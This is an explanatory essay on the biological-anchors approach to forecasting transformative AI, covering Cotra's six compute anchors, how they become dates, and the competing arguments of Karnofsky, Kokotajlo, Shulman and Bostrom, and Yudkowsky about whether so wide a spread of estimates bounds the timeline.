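# Does a wide spread of compute estimates constrain forecasts of human-level AI?

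## How compute estimates become a forecast date

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence estimate when computer systems will match people at intellectual work. Some forecasters start by estimating how much computation it would take to build such a system. They then project how much computation developers will be able to afford each year and find the first year in which that will be enough. Because nobody has built such a system, forecasters usually base their estimate of the computation it needs on biology, such as the human brain, a human childhood, or the whole of evolution.

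The most detailed forecast of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Her 2020 draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, derived six compute estimates, each from a different biological starting point. The estimates span a factor of more than 10^20, yet she combined them into a single forecast with a median of about 2052.

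A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Training is the process by which a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, learns to do a task. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes training in *Forecasting transformative AI* as massive trial and error, in which the network's output is compared with the right answer and its parameters are adjusted slightly, millions of times over. Cotra set out to estimate the total FLOP this process takes. When she wrote, the most expensive published training run was that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, which took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million.

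Cotra forecast the arrival of a "transformative model" rather than human-level AI. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, defines this as a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model could fall short of people in some respects and still automate enough science to qualify. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview for the podcast AXRP, Cotra said that it need not be a full artificial general intelligence. Readers often treat the two targets as the same. For example, Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* describes the report as being about when "human-level AI" would arrive. The confusion probably makes little difference to the arithmetic, since the anchors would look much the same under a somewhat different definition of the target.

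### The six anchors

Most of the anchors start from an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates this in four ways. The first is to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is to take a part of the brain whose job machines can already do and scale up from there. The third derives an upper limit from the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy that computation physically requires. The fourth, which the report covers only briefly, uses the amount of information the brain can move around internally. A rough version of the first method multiplies the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, by perhaps 0.1 to 2 firings a second each, which gives between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 events a second. Drawing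 on Carlsmith's report, Cotra took a central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, within a range of about 10^13 to 10^16.

Carlsmith says his methods give evidence that a given amount of compute is enough to perform the brain's tasks, provided somebody can write the right software, which may be very hard. They do not identify the minimum amount needed, because the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's way.

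The lifetime anchor is the simplest use of the compute estimate. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to grow into an adult at peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 10^24 FLOP, only ten times AlphaStar's training run. She raised this figure because machines learn from experience much less efficiently than people do. AlphaStar, for example, played for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She also cited a comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, in which artefacts tended to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. So she multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary, and got 10^27 FLOP. She also ruled out amounts of computation that developers had already tried, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

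At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years, or 10^16 seconds, ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, running at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any moment. That gives 10^25 FLOP every second and 10^41 FLOP in total. She left this median unadjusted, although she believed engineers could improve on natural selection, which worked with needlessly large populations and a noisy signal of fitness. By this count, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution, so the program should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Cotra took this as a sign that machine learning needs much less compute than evolution did. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions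 whether 10^41 is a safe ceiling.

The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight in the forecast, and they need a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person processes in one second. P is the number of parameters. K·P^α is the number of training examples the model needs, which grows with its size. H, the effective horizon, is how many subjective seconds the model must work before it gets one useful training signal.

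Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, because she thought current designs were somewhat worse than nature's. To estimate P, she noted that existing networks perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and assumed that a transformative model would run 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep pace with human speech and reactions. Her estimate centres on 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain. She used a central value of about 0.8 for α, so a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly six times the examples.

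The remaining quantity is the horizon, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets a training signal immediately. A model that spends subjective years on a theorem or a novel, and is scored only at the end, uses all those years of computation to get one signal. Cotra bases her argument for long horizons on evolution. A transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Natural selection presumably shaped that ability over many generations, and it took about a generation to reveal which of two animals was the better learner.

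Horizons could also be shorter, because developers can train a model to imitate experts, reward each step that a human judge approves of, or break a long task into short pieces. OpenAI's program for the game DOTA reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, though games last about 20 minutes. A toy calculation in the report suggests how uncertain the overall effective horizon is. Suppose a fixed fraction of the training examples goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to horizons of 32 years. The overall effective horizon is then 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2.

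Cotra therefore split the range of horizon lengths into three bands of three orders of magnitude each: from one second to about 17 minutes, from there to about 1.7 weeks, and from there to about 32 years. Everything else in the formula stays the same, so the horizon accounts for nearly all of the difference between the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP and the long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP. According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers found this treatment of task length the most contentious part of the analysis.

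The genome anchor uses the same formula with a much smaller P. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and Cotra assumed one parameter for each, with a horizon of one to 32 years. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, and engineers might be able to do something similar. The median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra was sceptical because such a network would perform millions of operations per parameter, compared with between one and a hundred in ordinary networks, and nobody knew how to design one. Also, if the genome anchor were right, training a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games as fast as a person does should have cost a little over $2 million, against about $200 million by the neural network estimate. Researchers had made various attempts at this kind of learning without success, which she took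 as some evidence against the anchor.

| Anchor | Biological quantity | How it becomes a compute requirement | Median, in FLOP (2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, about 10^24 FLOP | Multiply by about 1,000, then discount amounts already tried | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed, about 10^15 FLOP/s | Ten times brain speed, parameters in the usual ratio, one signal per second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
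| Genome | Brain speed, and 7.5 × 10^8 bytes in the genome | Ten times brain speed, one parameter per byte, one signal per 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed | As for the short horizon, but one signal per 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed | As for the short horizon, but one signal per 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
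| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | Used without a shift | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of the six | None | Requirement exceeds the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

These figures are from Cotra's own report. Secondary accounts sometimes differ. Epoch AI, for example, reverses two of her weights, giving the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%.

### From six estimates to one distribution

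Each weight in the table is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the smallest amount of computation that would be enough with 2020 methods. She set the weights partly by estimating how likely it was that a given anchor or a smaller one would be enough: 90% for evolution or anything smaller, 80% for the long horizon or anything smaller, and 35% for the three smallest anchors together. These are judgements, and she acknowledged that a reasonable person could disagree with them. She could see someone putting the 80% closer to a third, and thought that a 25% chance of all six anchors falling short could be defensible, where she had put 10%.

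Each anchor is a probability distribution several orders of magnitude wide, and the table shows only the medians. Before combining the distributions, Cotra trimmed their low ends. She set the probability to zero below the amount of compute used to train AlphaStar, because if 10^23 FLOP were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have trained one already. Between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, she applied a discount that shrinks as compute rises, since fewer firms had tried using that much. The trimming removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but little from the others. She then multiplied each distribution by its weight and added the results to form a mixture distribution.

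On the report's chart, the combined distribution runs from roughly 10^24 to roughly 10^50 FLOP, or about 26 orders of magnitude. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are only 13 orders of magnitude apart. Most of the probability lies well inside the ends of the full range. If one adds up the anchors' weights, starting with the anchor that requires the least compute, the total passes one half within the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of the combined distribution should be near 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP.

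Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months of thought would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2020, more than the wealth of the world. Forecasters can derive a date only by assuming that the price will fall and budgets will grow.

Cotra projected three trends, as summarized by Epoch AI. The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varies with the anchor. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Her evidence on algorithms came from image recognition. In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, she reported that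 by 2019 the best system needed about 44 times less computation than a 2012 system to reach the same accuracy, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because image recognition researchers had been working directly on efficiency.

For each year, Cotra could then find how much of the requirement distribution lay below the amount of computation the biggest spender could afford. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes this share as the probability that the required computation is attainable in that year. The probability is 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 2100 figure could not have exceeded 90%, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if all six anchors were too low.

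Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision, and the result changes considerably under other settings of the same model. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probabilities by 2036 as 18% in her best guess, 2% in her conservative version and 45% in her aggressive version. By 2100 they are 80%, 60% and 90%, respectively. She also thought the model was too optimistic about the near term, when regulation or another bottleneck could cause delay, and too pessimistic about the far term, by which time researchers will probably have found cheaper approaches. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the draft, that the specific numbers were still very much in flux.

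### Turning orders of magnitude into years

The step that makes a huge range of computation into a moderate range of dates is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that growth continues at a constant rate. Then the waiting time in years is

T = (R − C) / g

where R is the base-10 logarithm of the compute requirement and C is the base-10 logarithm of the effective compute now in use, meaning the computation in the largest training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. The growth rate g is in orders of magnitude per year. Because R and C are logarithms, each factor of ten in the requirement adds the same number of years, however large the requirement already is.

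If a system needs 10^36 FLOP and the largest run uses 10^24, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. Dividing the gap by g gives the wait in years. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, g is about 0.56 and the wait is about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, g is about 1.03 and the wait is about 12 years. Dividing the spread between two estimates by g likewise gives the difference between their forecast dates. Estimates that differ by a factor of 10^20 give dates about 36 years apart at the slower rate and about 19 years apart at the faster one, though g is uncertain as well.

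Cotra's dates are later than this calculation gives because growth in effective compute slows in her model. After 2025, her three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. She assumed spending of $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025. Doubling every two years, that spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP in the early 2040s. After that, it can grow only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year, and effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

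The slowdown has little effect on the dates for the cheaper anchors, which developers can afford by then or soon after, but it considerably delays the expensive ones. If the 2025 rate continued throughout, developers could afford the long-horizon median of 10^38 FLOP in about 2054. With the ceiling on spending, they could afford it in about 2061. For evolution's 10^41 FLOP, the ceiling moves the date from about 2062 to about 2072, and later still if algorithmic progress also reaches a limit. An extra factor of ten in compute therefore delays the date by about two and a half years early on and about four years once spending has reached its ceiling, which widens the top of the range of dates.

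People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how much it should influence a forecast. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on the date, for which very rough estimates can be good enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and critic of Cotra's report, holds that the computation biology used is no guide to when engineers will succeed, because machines will get there by different means. An intermediate position is that the estimates are evidence, but a range this wide should shift a forecast only slightly.

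## The case that a wide range still bounds the date

Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Bio Anchors, Cotra's model, but still finds it useful for judging which probabilities would be hard to defend. He does not expect it to pick out the most likely year for transformative AI, because it leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. He contrasts it with climate modeling, in which, as he understands it, scientists estimate each major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, then combine the estimates into a best guess.

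### Why an extravagant method sets a limit

Cotra argued, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that once developers can afford one route to transformative AI, it is plausible that someone succeeds by "that route or any cheaper route". For example, if developers could one day afford to train a network ten times the size of the brain on tasks that each take years to complete, somebody might build transformative AI in that very wasteful way. More probably, somebody would already have found a cheaper way, since researchers would have had decades to look. The cost of the wasteful method is therefore a soft upper bound, meaning a level by which success is likely, though not guaranteed.

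Such a bound can be very rough and still be useful. If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the ceiling moves the date by only three times as long as compute takes to grow tenfold. That is often precise enough for someone who wants to know whether human-level AI is likely this century.

Karnofsky doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on long tasks. He expects narrow systems to prove valuable first, attract money, attention and data, and gradually become less narrow until some combination of them can automate enough of science. An upper bound would still hold in that case, because developers would presumably take that path only if it were cheaper. The bound could fail if there are obstacles that computation cannot remove. Developers may find it prohibitively hard to give a system a huge number of tries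 at a task such as running a research project, and some tasks may not be learnable by trial and error at all.

The argument therefore has two parts, which a simple inequality keeps apart:

P(success by year Y) ≥ P(requirement affordable by year Y) × q

Here q is the probability that, if developers can afford the wasteful method by year Y, they will by then have made it or something cheaper work. The compute estimates supply only the first factor, the probability that developers can afford the method by year Y. Bio Anchors puts that at almost 80% for 2100. If q is 0.8, the probability of success by then is at least about 64%. Karnofsky does not calculate his figures this way, but much of his case supports a fairly high q. He argues that developers will have strong incentives to remove whatever obstacles remain, and several decades to do it.

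| By | Karnofsky's probability of transformative AI | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 to 90% |

Karnofsky's forecast for 2060 relies on Cotra's projection that developers will by then be able to afford arguably the largest training runs anyone could need, which he calls "swimming in compute". He also thought that the roughly 40 years remaining, about as long as had passed since the Apple IIe, was a long time in which to solve the other problems. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would take that to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers it here because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

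By 2100, developers should be able to afford as much computation as all the animals in history performed. That date was also about 80 years away when he wrote, longer than programmable digital computers had existed. He finds the scenarios for 2036 plausible, partly because profitable AI products could attract investment that speeds up progress and leads to more profitable products. But each scenario he has heard needs several uncertain things to go right. If long-horizon training is necessary, there will probably not be enough computation by then, and 15 years may be too short to assemble the data and training environments.

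These ranges are wide enough that a person could put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 at either 25% or 75% and stay within what Karnofsky considers reasonable. But they exclude the view that transformative AI is nowhere close and can be ignored, which in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he takes to be most people's starting point. For someone deciding whether to take the possibility seriously, excluding that view matters more than choosing between 2045 and 2060.

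The late limits also have better support than the early ones. Showing that one method needs a lot of compute doesn't rule out someone finding a method next year that needs much less. Karnofsky accepts this. He writes in the same reply that people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology will find no argument in Bio Anchors for changing their minds. He mainly objects that they bear the burden of proof and lack strong positive arguments. The 50% cap for 2036 therefore depends a good deal on general caution about forecasts, and the compute estimates mainly support the late limits.

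### A trillion times more computation

Karnofsky refers readers to Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) for the intuition behind "swimming in compute". "OOM" stands for order of magnitude. Kokotajlo, a philosopher, was investigating AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He fixes the amount of computation and asks what people could build with it, whereas Cotra asked how much computation a transformative model would need.

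In his thought experiment, computers become 10^12 times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and researchers have five years to use them. DeepMind still trains something like AlphaStar, but with 10^35 FLOP in place of 10^23. Kokotajlo sketches five projects that might follow:

- OmegaStar is a version of AlphaStar ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. It learns to play all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, which takes about 10^34 FLOP, and then learns to predict text, images and video.
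- Amp(GPT-7) is an imagined successor to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with 10^17 parameters. Developers link many calls to the model into "bureaucracies" that divide up large tasks, let 50,000 of these compete, and breed from the best for 50,000 generations.
- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a virtual world. The budget is a millionth of Cotra's figure for evolution, so the designers have to be a million times more efficient than nature. They start with large-brained land animals, make big brains cheap to maintain, and hand out food for solving puzzles.
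- Skunkworks makes engineering simulations much more detailed by spending a million times more computation on them, then evolves each design through 1,000 generations of 1,000 variants.
- Neuromorph starts from a scan of somebody's brain and fills in the missing details in random but biologically plausible ways. Simulating one such brain for a year takes about 10^25 FLOP, so the budget allows 10^10 attempts to find one that learns.

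Kokotajlo gave a 90% probability that transformative AI would appear in this scenario, and said he would have answered 99% if he had not allowed for unknown problems and other people's judgement. Cotra's distribution implies an answer of about 50%, because her median requirement is close to 10^35 FLOP. Her medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, just inside the budget. Anyone who agrees with Kokotajlo should therefore treat even that anchor as a soft upper bound, and the long-horizon anchor as far more computation than anyone is likely to need. He estimates that someone who answers 80% should move Cotra's median date from around 2050 to around 2040.

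A reviewer of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* praised it for starting from a fixed compute budget, because a forecaster who first imagines a technology and then estimates the compute it needs may overlook an easier way to do the same thing. But the reviewer objected that the five examples describe inputs and leave readers to imagine the outcomes. Knowing that Amp(GPT-7) goes through 50,000 generations is little help if nobody knows what 1,600 generations would achieve. Researchers could already have run a 1,600-generation search with GPT-3, using about as much compute as GPT-3's training, but had not. Kokotajlo replied that he could have argued more fully that the projects would succeed, and that he had hoped readers would explain why particular designs would fail.

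One reader questioned Neuromorph by pointing to the nematode, which has only 302 neurons. The same kind of search on a simulated nematode would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which costs a few dollars, so if computation were the main obstacle, researchers should have had a convincing artificial worm long before. Kokotajlo answered that worm neurons may be unusually hard to simulate, since genes can specify each one individually, and that his project did not need a faithful copy. He agreed that Neuromorph was the least promising of the five projects. After discussions like this he lowered his overall answer to 80%, mainly because performance might stop improving with scale or long-horizon training might prove necessary after all.

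His probability remains a judgement about five machines that nobody has built, but the five would have to fail for partly different reasons. A limit on how far language models can improve would stop Amp(GPT-7) from working and leave Crystal Nights mostly unaffected. That difference is a better reason for confidence than the size of the budget alone. It is a weaker reason if all five share some hidden difficulty. Judging by the worm, they might all depend on design details that researchers cannot discover just by running more computation.

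### Even a flat distribution makes a forecast

A sceptic might reject all these judgements and accept only that the compute requirement lies somewhere in an enormous range, but even that implies a probability of human-level AI in the next decade.

Cotra's combined distribution ranges from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Suppose the probability is spread evenly over these 26 orders of magnitude, and effective compute has reached 10^27 FLOP without anyone building a transformative model. This eliminates the lowest three orders of magnitude, so each of the remaining 23 has a probability of 1/23, or about 4.3%. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it covers about 10.3 orders of magnitude in ten years. The probability of reaching the requirement within the decade is then 10.3/23, or about 45%.

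The inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Top of the range, in FLOP | Chance within ten years at 10.7-fold a year | Chance within ten years at 3.6-fold a year | Median wait at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | 74% | 40% | 7 years |
| 10^50 | 45% | 24% | 11 years |
| 10^80 | 19% | 10% | 26 years |

Facts about the human brain affect this calculation only through the ends of the range. Raising the top from 10^50 to 10^80 FLOP cuts the ten-year probability at the faster rate from 45% to about 19%. If the forecaster is instead sure that a transformative model needs at least 10^30 FLOP, the probability falls from 45% to about 36%, because the first three orders of magnitude of growth cannot produce such a model.

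Calling the distribution "flat" involves two further assumptions. One is that the forecaster spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. Spreading it evenly over the number of operations would put nine-tenths of it between 10^49 and 10^50 FLOP and leave almost nothing for the next decade. Orders of magnitude are the more natural scale for someone who doesn't know even roughly how large the requirement is, but using them is still a choice. The other assumption is that some amount of computation within the range would certainly be enough. A forecaster who holds back a quarter of the probability, in case computation alone is never enough, gets 34% instead of 45%. Slower growth would reduce the figure further.

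A sceptic can therefore keep the ten-year probability low only by expecting slower growth, doubting that computation is enough, or setting both ends of the range much higher. A sceptic who sets the upper end very high needs to justify it, because an estimate based on the history of life seems to be a natural upper limit.

### Is evolution a safe ceiling?

Natural selection produced human intelligence, so the computation it used appears to be enough to produce such intelligence. Small animals account for most of Cotra's estimate of that computation, 10^41 FLOP, because there are so many of them. She assumed 10^21 nematodes, which together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, though she thought their number could be ten times higher or lower. The seven billion people alive when she wrote perform nearly as much, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, but humans evolved recently and were rare before farming. Ten million early humans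 would have performed about 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth as much as the nematodes. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the number of nematodes and how much computation each one performs.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made an earlier estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, starting from insects. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model, about a million with an electrically realistic one, and thousands of times more with the most detailed. They concluded that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to rerun a billion years of evolution in one year, although the inputs they list seem to give a lower end nearer 10^34. Over the whole year, their published range comes to between about 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP,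 and Cotra's figure is in the lower part of that range.

Shulman and Bostrom doubted that anyone could supply this much computing power. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 FLOP/s, and they thought that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. But natural selection is inefficient. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of its selective power goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. Engineers could avoid a lot of this, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The estimate therefore sets only a very loose upper limit, since the true requirement could be far lower and computers may not reach the limit within a century.

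A more recent estimate, by the forecaster Ege Erdil, treats the Earth as a computer powered by sunlight, with an energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so this budget limits the number of operations. After large reductions for energy that evolution did not use and for the inefficiency of real physical systems, he arrived at about 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), replaced the physical minimum with the energy a person uses. They reasoned that this should give an upper bound, because the average joule reaching the Earth surely produces less computation than a joule in a human body or brain. The bound was 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the whole body's energy and 6 × 10^40 using the brain's, both slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses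 were much lower, about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

The agreement with Cotra is less reassuring than it looks. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts or so performs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying that by Erdil's full energy budget over a billion years gives about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude above Ahuja and Schmidt's higher bound. They must therefore have made large further reductions or used different inputs, and the comparison with human efficiency does not by itself establish a ceiling near 10^41 FLOP. They published the work as an unpolished draft after two months of part-time research, and they warn that converting energy to FLOP in this way might be fundamentally flawed.

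#### The missing environment

Cotra counted only the activity of nervous systems. Nuño Sempere objected, in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, that anyone who reruns evolution also has to simulate the world in which animals evolved. The compute required depends on how detailed that world needs to be. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft throughout evolutionary history would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running the hardware for one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere would take 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside 10^41 FLOP. At the other extreme, they report an estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom, which assumes an implausibly low one operation per atom per second.

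Shulman and Bostrom anticipated the objection. They thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. Designers could build an artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning and problem solving, and they could test a creature's abilities without simulating its whole life.

A rough calculation partly supports this reply. Doubling Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP would hardly affect a forecast, and it would provide 10^25 FLOP to simulate each second of the environment. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for every plot ten metres square, about four times what Minecraft needs. But if each of the 10^21 worms needed its own world of Minecraft's quality, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. So the reply works if creatures can share a fairly simple world, which is plausible, though nobody has shown it. Searching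 for a good environment would also take computation, which Cotra's total doesn't include.

#### Only the winners can look back

Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with the possibility that it takes such extraordinary luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, any intelligent beings would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet. If luck played a large part on Earth, repeating the Earth's computation would probably fail, and engineers would need to rerun the histories of many planets to expect one success.

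How much this should worry a forecaster depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every member of that group comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so the existence of people is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be 10^1000 times as many civilizations, and this outweighs almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that readers may object to settling a question about evolution with so few facts about it.

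They therefore look for evidence that counts even without the second assumption. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors, but not that octopuses, crows or elephants would also be clever. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. This is good evidence that the path from simple nervous systems to fairly capable brains was not extraordinarily hard. It is weaker evidence about the stages before and after, because nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and no other animal has independently reached the human level.

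The timing of evolution gives another clue. Intelligence may have required several hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all of them happen in time, the steps tend to be spaced fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of the habitable period. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, which implies fewer than eight such steps in its history. Probably at most one happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But even one step could have been hard enough to make rerunning evolution hopeless. The best case for AI developers is that the hard steps came before nervous systems, in the chemistry of early life, which engineers can skip.

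Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection either fails completely or is moderately weakened, depending on which theory of observers is right. Ahuja and Schmidt summarize Erdil's attempt to quantify the objection, which raises the evolution figure by zero to six orders of magnitude. The figure does not rise if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years, because evenly spaced hard steps would put the last one about 300 million years ago, before any of these abilities appeared.

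These corrections are easier to judge as dates. In Cotra's model, developers can afford 10^41 FLOP in about 2072, and each further factor of ten takes about four years. Erdil's 10^45 FLOP would become affordable in the late 2080s, and 10^47 in the mid-2090s. A ceiling based on evolution could be about seven orders of magnitude too low without the date passing 2100. Most of the proposed corrections are smaller than that, but an atom-by-atom simulation and the high end of the range for detailed neurons are larger. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the simulated world as quickly as they reduce the compute needed for the networks, but Cotra's evidence for that trend came only from machine learning.

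### Could a known method stop improving?

Yudkowsky raises a different objection to the neural network anchors. They depend on the assumption that something like current methods would work at a large enough scale, which he thinks is probably false. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky suspects that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a human brain would mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. If so, the long-horizon anchor's 10^38 FLOP is not an upper bound, because a model trained with that much compute would still fall short of human-level AI.

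Karnofsky replies that he does not expect the exact GPT architecture to produce transformative AI either, but he thinks something fairly similar would be a strong contender, especially if researchers also had decades to invent improvements and build better training environments. Yudkowsky called the assumption "not only tentative but probably false", while Karnofsky calls a slightly modified version "tentative and probably true". He adds that neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade and had been among the leading approaches for much of AI's history, so he would not confidently expect a new approach to dominate by 2040.

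They disagree about q in the inequality above, and no biological measurement can settle that. Yudkowsky's objection applies somewhat less to the evolution anchor, because natural selection did not level off before it reached human intelligence. A simulation of it in too simple a world still might.

Yudkowsky also expects the first successful design to be so unlike current ones that Cotra's quantities may not apply to it. It might, for example, have a large component that is not a neural network. That would invalidate a best guess based on the number of parameters and training examples. An upper bound can still hold if the new design arrives early, but not if the design is necessary and takes longer to discover than the computation takes to become affordable.

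## The case that the estimates say nothing about the date

Yudkowsky's doubts about scaling up current networks are part of his broader argument that even a perfect measurement of the brain's computation would give forecasters almost no information about when human-level AI will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents this argument as an imaginary dialogue. The characters he argues with include the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing speed to predict when human-level AI would arrive; "OpenPhil", who defends Cotra's report; and Humbali, who keeps urging him to be humbler. Yudkowsky wrote all the parts, including the objections from "OpenPhil".

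### Three quantities and one graph

On Yudkowsky's account the date depends on three things: how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year t for which

hardware available(t) ≥ hardware required(knowledge(t))

Forecasters can graph the growth of available computing power, and Moravec extrapolated it well. But nobody has a good graph of knowledge about how to build AI, and nobody knows how quickly the hardware requirement falls as that knowledge grows. The brain provides at most one data point, which is the amount of computation natural selection needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's.

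Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that says the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Suppose the law is exactly true and the cleverest people have an IQ of 190. The danger begins in 15 years if destroying the world now takes an IQ of 200, and in 60 years if it takes 230. A forecaster who knows the trend perfectly but has made up the starting level still has no idea of the date.

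Cotra's model does include all three quantities, and it assumes that better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubts that this rate describes anything real and tests it against the past. The rate seems to imply that researchers in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, which DeepMind built a decade later. But researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep, and adding computation to their existing methods did not help much.

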